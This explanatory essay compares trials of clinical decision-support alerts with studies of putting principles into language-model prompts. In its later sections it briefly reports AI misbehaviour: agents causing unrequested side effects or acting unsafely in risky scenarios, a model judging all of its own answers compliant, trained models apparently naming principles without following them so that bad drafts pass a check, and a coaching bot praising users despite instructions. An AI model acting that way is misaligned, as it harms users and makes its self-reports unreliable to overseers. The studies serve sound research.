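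In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors amount to about 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points, close to the average gain in Kwan's review. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

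These results came only after Penda had worked on getting clinicians to respond to alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, a rate similar to that of colleagues for whom the model ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda judged most of the red alerts to be sound. It then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

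Treatment errors followed the same pattern, with a reduction of 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% afterwards. We can't attribute all of the improvement to coaching, because Penda was also making the tool faster and adjusting its prompt during that first month. Still, a message that fits the case was evidently not enough to change behaviour.

The colours were an informative but far from perfect guide to treatment errors. The reviewing doctors found such errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green, although doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. For the choice of tests, the colours bore no relation to the error rate. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting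 and couldn't keep medicine down. The tool could not help when clinicians left the crucial detail out of the notes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later, larger test of patients' health, a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which means no effect.

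The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Individual patients may well have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would have missed "on any other day".

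The process measures were mixed. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, with odds ratios of about 1.7. This result is the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the care of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

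The panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, a far better record than the sepsis model or most drug alerts had. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so these figures are probably closer to what a clinic could expect from messages that fit the case without a sustained campaign to promote their use.

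## When does a clinical message do harm?

One way to get clinicians to follow sound advice is to make it harder to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial of an alert about two drugs that are dangerous together. Clinicians followed the alert far more often, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early because some patients had waited too long for drugs they needed.

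### A stop that was hard to get past

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considers this one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter, so the alert was not trivial.

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops, which usually require only an acknowledgement, from hard stops, which block the order or require a substantial step first. Strom's team built a "nearly hard stop". Prescribers who wanted to order a particular pair of drugs together had to phone the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this stop or to the usual practice,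 in which a pharmacist contacted the prescriber.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. The gain of 44 percentage points is more than seven times the average in Kwan's review. The ten-minute limit may make the stop look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order later.

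After six months, the researchers had identified four patients in the stop group whose treatment was delayed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The main measure could not have revealed the problem, because a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success.

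At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the stop prevented roughly 85 more. Excluding the four delayed orders, that is about 20 for each known delay. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much bleeding the stop prevented and how dangerous the delays were.

The ethics board had originally refused to approve the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that giving the control group only the usual arrangement would be unethical.

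### An informational alert and unexplained deaths

An alert may do harm even if it doesn't block any action. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that alerted clinicians when a patient had acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of some of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. The condition affects about 15% of hospital patients, but clinicians record fewer than half of the cases. The pop-up appeared when anyone authorized to place orders opened the patient's record, and it linked to a list of low-risk tests.

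The trial covered 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Software randomly determined whether each patient's clinicians would see the alert. The alert changed clinicians' behaviour slightly. They recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% of those without it, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8% respectively. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had worsening kidney injury, received dialysis or died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

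The result was more worrying among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals. In the alert group, 15.6% died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% with usual care. The relative risk was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31) after adjustment for differences between the patients.

Wilson and colleagues give reasons to take this difference in death rates seriously. The P value was 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in a single comparison. The death rate under usual care also matched the rate at these hospitals two years earlier, so the difference was not due to an unusually low death rate in the control group.

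There are also good reasons to doubt this finding. The team had planned to compare hospitals, but it divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so a striking difference in one of those splits is less surprising than the P value suggests. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died both with and without the alert. At the teaching hospitals, 7.9% died with the alert and 9.0% without it. Either the alert had opposite effects in the two kinds of hospital, or chance accounts for at least part of the pattern.

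Nobody has found a mechanism linking the alert to the deaths. Wilson's BMJ essay *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021) reports that staff reviewed every death at the two hospitals and found ordinary causes such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis. Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts explained the deaths. The alert might have distracted clinicians from more urgent problems or led them to do something unnecessary. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. But they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

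The same group then tested more specific advice. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that named drugs that might be affecting the patient's kidneys. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024), a doctor and a pharmacist wrote recommendations for each patient within an hour. They did this before randomisation, and only half the patients' clinicians received the recommendations, so the researchers could count how often clinicians took the same steps without the advice.

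| Trial | Patients | Change in care (message vs usual care) | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death (message vs usual care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | 6,030 | Diagnosis recorded: 70.0% vs 63.0% | 21.3% vs 20.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | 5,060 | A listed drug stopped: 61.1% vs 55.9% | 23.1% vs 25.3% |
| Aklilu and colleagues, 2024 | 4,003 | Recommendations carried out: 33.8% vs 24.3% | 19.8% vs 18.4% |

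None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The largest change in behaviour came with a slightly worse result for patients, even though specialists had written the advice. The 2023 trial found a benefit among patients taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, but stopping those drugs seemed to account for only about a tenth of that benefit. This subgroup result deserves the same caution as the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals.

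A wider review does not suggest that kidney alerts generally increase deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). Patients in the alert groups were 16% more likely to receive dialysis, but that evidence is of very low certainty. The extra dialysis could reflect overtreatment or timely treatment.

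### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount the evidence against it. It can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning (an error of omission). Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observe in *Automation bias* that most research shows better overall performance with decision support but often overlooks the new errors such support can introduce.

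*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

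Those figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below its unaided level. Wrong advice can also affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

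Randomised studies have started to find the same problem with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a leading model gave wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested suggestions given while doctors were still questioning the patient, and also reports a sign of overreliance.

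A trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by other doctors, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

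Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right and how far people defer to it. Suppose clinicians decide correctly in a share *p* of cases alone, a share *a* with right advice and a share *b* with wrong advice. Advice that is right in a share *q* of cases improves their decisions if

*q* > (*p* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, the advice must be right more than 60% of the time to improve their accuracy. If they trust it more, so that the last two figures become 95% and 20%, it must be right more than 67% of the time. If they always follow it, it must be right more than 70% of the time, which is their accuracy alone.

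Improving the software would reduce the total number of errors, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) warns that people check highly accurate systems less, so they are worse at catching the errors that remain. Researchers have tried teaching clinicians about the bias, exposing them to the software's failures and reminding them to verify its advice, all with little success. Some participants followed the advice even after looking at the information that contradicted it.

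### When two correct rules disagree

A message can also be wrong for a patient even when the rule behind it is sound. Experts mostly write each guideline for one disease, but many hospital patients have several. Renin-angiotensin-aldosterone system inhibitors are a standard treatment for heart failure, so a heart failure rule may trigger a message to continue them. If the patient develops acute kidney injury, a kidney rule may trigger a message to consider stopping them.

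Even these drugs' effect on the kidneys is uncertain. Wilson's team explains in the 2023 paper that the drugs lower the pressure that filters waste from the blood, but may also improve blood flow and help the kidneys recover. The alert raised the share of patients who stopped the drugs from 62% to 71%, with no effect on clinical outcomes. The researchers suggest that the harms and benefits may balance, and that future studies could look separately at patients with heart failure, who made up about a third of that trial.

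If both rules were hard stops, one would prevent the doctor from continuing the drug and the other from stopping it. Designers could write an exception for this pair of diseases, but 20 diseases make 190 pairs, and some patients have three or more diseases. The warfarin rule needed exceptions too. About 300 patients a year at two Penn hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes with good reason, as in some patients with HIV. So someone who knows the patient needs a way to override the rule.

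Goals can conflict, just as diseases can. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites a study of an alert intended to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced the alert. The alert may not have caused the rise, but a study that measured only antibiotic use would have missed the additional infections. Such reports are exceptions in the review, where almost all of the 69 studies found that alerts improved prescribing.

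### How hard should a message be to dismiss?

Clinicians ignore messages that are easy to dismiss, but if a message is hard to dismiss, its errors reach patients. A hard stop therefore suits a rule that has very few exceptions, when patients can tolerate a delay. The warfarin rule seemed to meet both conditions, and its designers had given clinicians a way to override the stop, but four patients still waited too long for treatment.

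The same trade-off could affect language models. A model that follows a principle almost without exception will also follow it in cases the principle's writers didn't foresee. Adding a constitution can also lower a model's scores.

A compromise is to let clinicians proceed if they give a reason, which has helped in some trials. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians and a different risky combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to the University of Pennsylvania's trial registration, the alert made prescribers pause and enter a reason for overriding it. They responded as desired to 25% of these alerts and 28% of ordinary ones that required no response. The two trials involved different drugs and control groups, so comparing them doesn't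 measure exactly what the phone call added. Still, typing a reason was evidently too small an obstacle to change what these clinicians did.

After the warfarin trial, the Penn hospitals continued to have pharmacists call prescribers. A pharmacist can hear why a patient needs both drugs and doesn't hold up the order in the meantime, but the hospital has to pay for the pharmacist's time.

Another response is to test messages for harm before releasing them widely. Richardson (2020), in *How Should Clinicians’ Performance Be Assessed*, discusses a fictional patient who dies after a trainee accepts a ventilator's default settings. She recommends a small trial of a similar tool where the stakes are low, followed by a limited release with close monitoring. Richardson argues that most decision support tools in American hospitals have never had such tests, and that designers include many of them because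 they make intuitive sense.

Small trials can miss serious problems, however. The warfarin stop produced four known delays in 194 alerts, or about 2%. At that rate, a pilot with 50 alerts would have about a one in three chance of finding no delays. Researchers also need to look for benefits and harms in the same study. AHRQ's review found that evidence on benefits and evidence on harms usually come from different studies in different settings, which makes the net effect hard to estimate.

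When and where researchers check for harm also matters. The Yale team's halfway safety check in the 2021 trial took place before either non-teaching hospital had joined. Under the new procedure, which Coons describes in a report for Relias Media, the team starts at teaching hospitals, checks for harm halfway through, and only then expands to non-teaching hospitals, where it checks again. In the 2023 trial, the first check found no sign of harm, but the ethics board still refused to let the non-teaching hospitals join. This decision protected their patients from a possible risk in the trial but left the suspicion of harm untested. Yet a hospital can switch on such an alert in routine care with no real oversight, as Wilson points out in the BMJ essay.

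## What happens when principles are written into a model's prompt?

A developer can add principles to a language model's prompt as easily as a hospital can switch on an alert. The added text often changes the model's answers considerably, especially when it requires something the model wouldn't otherwise do. But the same text can improve one model's answers and worsen another's. Much of the evidence also comes from language models grading answers.

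### How text in the context acts

A model breaks its context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of processing blocks. In each block, a step called attention adjusts a token's numbers using the tokens before it, and a small neural network then uses its weights to transform the result. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the context begins with "suggest a human expert where relevant", that sentence has some influence on later tokens through attention. A word like "adviser" may then become more likely in the answer to the tenant.

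Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe this effect as if the text had changed the weights. For a single block, let *a* be the output of attention without the principle, *d* the difference the principle makes, and *W* the weights that multiply the result. With the principle in the context, the network works with *W*(*a* + *d*). It would get exactly the same numbers without the principle if its weights were *W* + Δ*W*, where

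Δ*W* = (*W d*) *a*ᵀ ÷ ‖*a*‖²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Suppose each list held only one number, with *W* = 4, *a* = 2 and *d* = 1. With the principle, the result is 4 × (2 + 1) = 12. Without it, the weight would have to rise from 4 to 6 to give the same result, and the formula gives this increase as (4 × 1) × 2 ÷ 4 = 2.

The computer never makes this change, so the stored weight stays at 4. If the developer removes the principle, *d* and Δ*W* both become zero, and the principle's direct effect ends. Earlier answers written under the principle can still influence later ones if they remain in the context. The equivalent change also differs from token to token, so the same principle can strongly affect one part of an answer and barely affect another.

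Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to later, more realistic blocks. Both teams ran their experiments on simple numerical tasks. The mathematics holds for any text, including irrelevant text, so it explains how a principle can affect a model but doesn't predict whether the model will follow it.

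The effect of principles in a prompt depends on how the model was trained. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model on a constitution and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Putting the constitution in the system prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

### Ten models and four conditions

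MedConstBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares ten open models' answers on medical ethics with no constitution in the prompt and with each of three constitutions. Half of its 800 questions are clinical dilemmas that Claude drafted from real cases and people then checked. The rest come from a public set of more general ethics questions.

The researchers scored the answers on the four standard dimensions of medical ethics: autonomy (the patient's right to decide), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice (fair treatment). Each dimension has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The other nine models graded every answer, making more than 3.4 million judgments in total, and the researchers averaged their scores.

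Averaging the published scores for the ten models on the clinical dilemmas gives these results:

| Dimension | No constitution | American Medical Association | World Health Organization | Short safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Non-maleficence | 1.77 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| Beneficence | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Justice | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
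| Overall | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.65 |

Scores improved mainly on autonomy and justice, where models started lowest, and hardly at all on beneficence. Kwan similarly found that clinical messages had more effect where baseline adherence was low. The similarity may only reflect a ceiling effect, since a score of 1.89 out of 2 can rise by no more than 0.11.

However, a low starting score did not guarantee a gain. The short safety text slightly lowered the average scores for autonomy and justice, and lowered the overall score of five of the ten models. The text is about avoiding harm, and only the average score for non-maleficence rose. The World Health Organization (WHO) guidance stresses autonomy and equitable access to care, and produced its largest gains on those subjects. The scoring probably exaggerates this pattern, because an answer scores 1 if it addresses a consideration only implicitly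 and 2 if it does so explicitly and with good grounds. A model that has just read about equity may score higher by mentioning it more often, without giving better advice.

Eight of the ten models got their highest overall score on the dilemmas with the WHO guidance, though for two of them it beat the American Medical Association (AMA) principles by only 0.01. The guidance lowered the overall score of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, from 1.57 to 1.25. Its scores fell on all four dimensions, including beneficence, which dropped from 1.78 to 1.37, so its answers seem to have become worse in general rather than shifting from one ethical concern to another. On the public questions, the same guidance raised the model's score slightly, from 1.70 to 1.72. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

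That one failure also distorts the average. Without Llama-3-8B, the WHO guidance would average 1.78 on the dilemmas, clearly ahead of the AMA principles at 1.72, but the two are almost level when that model is included. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss how well the guidance usually works and how badly it can fail.

### Choosing a constitution for each model

Yang and colleagues propose choosing a constitution separately for each model, under a rule they call "do no harm". First, the developer tests the model with and without each constitution. A constitution *c* is allowed for a model *m* only if, on every dimension *P*,

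Score*ₚ*(*m*, *c*) − Score*ₚ*(*m*, no constitution) ≥ −0.1

Among the allowed options, the developer picks the one that scores highest on whichever dimension matters most for the intended use. Using no constitution is always allowed, because its difference from itself is zero.

For Llama-3-8B on the clinical dilemmas, the differences are:

| Constitution | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice | Allowed? |
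|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.07 | Yes |
| WHO | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.26 | No |
| Short safety text | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.17 | No |

The rule excludes the WHO guidance on all four dimensions and the safety text on two. If justice is the priority, the remaining options are the AMA principles (score 1.37) and no constitution (1.30), so the developer uses the AMA principles.

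With this procedure, the lowest overall score among the ten models was 1.67, compared with 1.25 if every model had used the WHO guidance. The procedure did as well as an "oracle" that always picks the best constitution for each model, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose the constitutions and measured the results on the same questions.

The researchers also tried the procedure on three further models, and it again made the best choice on both sets of questions. But the WHO guidance was best or joint best in all six cases, so a developer who always used it would have done equally well. These results therefore don't show whether the procedure can identify another model, like Llama-3-8B, for which the WHO guidance is not the best choice.

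For a developer, the most useful result may be that the test can be small. A sample of 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as all 400 about nine times in ten, and the worst mistake lowered the overall score by 0.018 points.

### Checking the draft

In all these tests, the principles come before the answer. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check after the answer. The method needs no training and uses the same model throughout.

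The model first writes an answer with the whole constitution in its context. It then rates the draft against each principle from 1 (violates it completely) to 5 (conforms completely). If every rating is at least 3, the draft becomes the final answer. Otherwise, the model receives the constitution, the question, the draft and the ratings, and writes a critique followed by a new version. The critique has to come first so that it can influence the revision instead of justifying it afterwards. The model could repeat the cycle, but Bell and colleagues ran it once.

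In their worked example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The draft answer summarises American rules and suggests consulting the police or a licensed dealer. The model scores this draft 4 for recognising the limits of an AI's role, a principle that includes the tenant's instruction about human experts. But it scores the draft only 2 for considering different cultural perspectives, which triggers a revision that adds a paragraph about how communities differ in their views of gun ownership.

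Bell and colleagues tested the method with two constitutions on 1,000 prompts, most of them designed to provoke bad answers. They chose principles that developers had not trained the models to follow, such as including major events in American history. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers, and a grade of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table gives the average violation rate per principle, so the share of answers that violated at least one principle was higher.

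| Model | Twelve principles, prompt only | Twelve principles, with check | Ten principles, prompt only | Ten principles, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The check reduced violations in every case, often by more than half. It had less effect on average grades. For GPT-4.1-mini with twelve principles, the average rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, because most drafts were already good and the check mainly fixed the few bad ones.

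The constitution had made a much larger difference. Without it in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.68 on the same twelve principles. These include gentle humour and the Lakota practice of thinking seven generations ahead, and few models would do either without being asked. The gain therefore shows that a prompt can produce unfamiliar behaviour, but not how much a prompt adds when training already covers the principle. With a more familiar constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4.1-mini violated each principle in only 0.27% of answers before any check and 0.20% after it.

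### What the check costs

Developers usually pay by the token, so the check makes each answer more expensive. With the twelve principles, it raised the average number of tokens used per answer from 742 to 3,717, about five times as many. The increase was smaller with the familiar constitution, from 159 to 591, because fewer drafts needed revision.

Bell and colleagues also compared Reflect with an adapted version of Self-Refine, an older self-correction method. On the twelve principles, one round of Self-Refine used 7,277 tokens and left a violation rate of 1.8%, while repeated rounds used 20,744 tokens and left 1.4%. The researchers call these rates comparable with Reflect's 3.5%, but one round of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect. Where a violation is serious, a developer might well accept the extra tokens.

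More revision is not always better, though. On the familiar constitution, the violation rate rose from 0.27% to 0.60% after one round of Self-Refine. These rates would be consistent with four violations in 1,500 grades before revision and nine after, so the rise could be chance. It is also consistent with the worry that revising a good answer can make it worse, which is one reason Reflect doesn't revise good drafts.

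Putting the constitution's twelve principles in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt slightly lowered its accuracy on 500 general-knowledge questions, from 87.6% to 85.8%, a difference of nine questions. Adding the check did not lower accuracy further.

The revised answers can also serve as training data. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of them, and the resulting model averaged 4.60 with no constitution in its prompt, almost as high as the full method. Training the model instead to prefer revised answers to drafts barely helped (1.70).

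Running Reflect on these trained models could give worse answers than running it on an ordinary model. Bell and colleagues suspect that the trained models had learned to name the principles without following them, which let bad drafts pass the check.

### Why a check can succeed where advice failed

When a model writes its first sentence to the tenant, it can't yet check whether the finished answer leaves out the housing adviser. When it reviews a draft, the whole text is in the context, so it can find an omission or a lack of balance. The task is also narrower, because the model only has to judge whether the text satisfies each of the twelve principles, rather than follow them all while answering the question. Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising violations than at avoiding them.

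A model can rewrite its answer before the tenant sees any of it. This gives it a practical advantage over clinicians like Penda's, who found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to a patient.

The experiment doesn't prove that the timing of the check causes the improvement. A model that uses Reflect also generates more text and often gets a second attempt at the answer. A fairer comparison would include answers produced with the same number of tokens and a second attempt, but without ratings against the principles.

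The benefit may also shrink as models improve. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the check raised the average grade by 0.51 for the smallest and by only 0.07 for the largest, which already averaged 4.85. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so they can correct a draft without a separate procedure.

A check is also useless if the model approves everything it writes. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification of good behaviour and had the same model judge whether its answers complied. In a pilot test, every sampled answer passed. The questions may have been easy and the answers compliant, or the model may have judged them too leniently. Either way, a procedure like Reflect would not have revised any of the sampled answers.

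### Can models grade models?

Both benchmarks depend on language models as judges, and both teams compared those judges with people. For MedConstBench, three people scored 100 answers. Their average score had a correlation of 0.76 with the model judges' average, close to the 0.79 between individual people. The correlation for a single model judge was only 0.59, which supports using a panel. The judges agreed with one another least on justice, the dimension with the largest gains.

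For Reflect, 50 people rated a sample of answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on whether an answer violated a principle in 89% of cases for one constitution and 81% for the other, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But when violations are rare, two judges who seldom report any will agree on most answers, even if they never flag the same one. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 spots the violations that matter.

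Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge probably gives higher scores to answers that mention each principle explicitly. In one of their examples, a user asks for ways to cause psychological harm through online harassment, and the model declines and offers support. It then gives its draft 1 out of 5 for "appropriate gentle humor", so it adds a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. Under this scoring, the joke improves adherence. A person might say that humour was inappropriate there and that leaving it out was equivalent to an appropriate override.

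In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed all 17,930 turns of real conversations in which a GPT-4o program helped young adults reflect on their careers. They used language models for most of the labelling, after testing the models against two human coders.

The program mostly followed the rules that are easy to check by counting. In the larger of two studies, 72% of its replies stayed within the two-sentence limit. The same prompt told it not to be "overly agreeable", yet it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, although many of these were brief openers such as "Great". The prompt also told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of turns. The rate was about the same in the other study, where the prompt never asked for challenge. The instruction therefore seems to have had no effect, which a benchmark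 of easily counted rules would not have shown.

The study also tracked how people fared. The amount of praise had no detectable link with any outcome, so breaking a principle is not always harmful. People whom the program pressed more often to decide ended with more doubts about their careers, though this is only an association.

### Results from newer models

Both benchmarks tested models that were well behind the best available when the results appeared. Several 2026 studies tested more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though developers have since released stronger ones. Most of these studies concern agents, which can do damage by acting as well as by giving bad answers.

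*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to stop and ask before changing anything outside the agent's own workspace or anything the user had not named. It used 115 tasks with a particular risk of side effects and changed only the system prompt.

| Model | Side effects without the instruction | Side effects with it | Goals completed without it | Goals completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
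| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Even capable models therefore changed their behaviour a great deal when given a written rule, but they completed fewer tasks. Hard stops in hospitals involve a similar trade-off. With a milder instruction, to list all intended changes before making them, GPT-5.4's goal completion fell by only about four points. But side effects fell only to 13.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

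A rule about private information also reduced violations, but many remained. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), the most explicit of three wordings listed the protected kinds of record, such as health and financial records. It cut the violation rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each more explicit wording worked better than the last. In medicine, by contrast, more specific recommendations made little difference in some direct comparisons.

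*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared the effects of two prompt texts on 12 agents across 1,072 risky scenarios. One told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently, and the other warned it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. Most agents behaved more safely with the warning. The Claude models improved little because they behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of scenarios overall and had little room to improve. The study didn't test agents without either text, so part of the difference may come from the first text making agents bolder.

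Abstract values seem harder to instil through a prompt than concrete rules. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) prompted three agents with a ranking of five moral values, such as care and fairness, and inferred from the agents' actions how they actually ranked them. On average, 1.3 of the five values were in the intended position, compared with one expected from a random order, so by this measure the prompt achieved very little. However, the measure ignores partial success. With GPT-5.4, no value reached its exact intended position, but care, which should have come first, rose from fifth place to second.

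The same ranking worked much better as a "skill", a set of instructions built into the software that runs the agent, with 3.7 values in the intended position. However, the researchers tested skills in three software systems and counted each agent's best result, while they tested the prompt in only one, which was different and simpler. Some of the advantage may come from the software or from picking the best result. Still, GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole ranking in one of the three skill systems, so it could act on the values even though putting the ranking in its prompt had not been enough.

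## Do more principles, or repeated ones, weaken each other?

A developer who finds that one principle works will probably add more. In the New York clinics, clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit, and language models might likewise follow a smaller share of principles when given more.

Several things could make a model less likely to suggest a housing adviser to the tenant. The system prompt might contain fifty other principles. The tenant might paste in a long lease, mostly about the garden and the parking space, which adds both length and irrelevant text to the context. Or she might ask about withholding rent after forty other messages, when the instruction is far back in the context. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to test them separately.

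### More principles mean more chances to fail

Suppose a model follows each principle in 98% of answers, and breaking one principle doesn't change its chance of breaking another. The chance that an answer follows all *n* principles is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten principles and 36% for fifty. To follow all fifty in 90% of answers, the model would have to follow each one about 99.8% of the time.

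No principle weakens another in this calculation, because each has the same 98% chance whether it is alone or listed with 49 others. Overload would mean that each principle's chance falls as the list grows.

The calculation also depends on failures being independent. If they all occurred in the same 2% of answers, the other 98% would have none, however long the list was.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

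The best-known experiment is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each to include a particular word. With 500 instructions, the best model included only 68% of the words.

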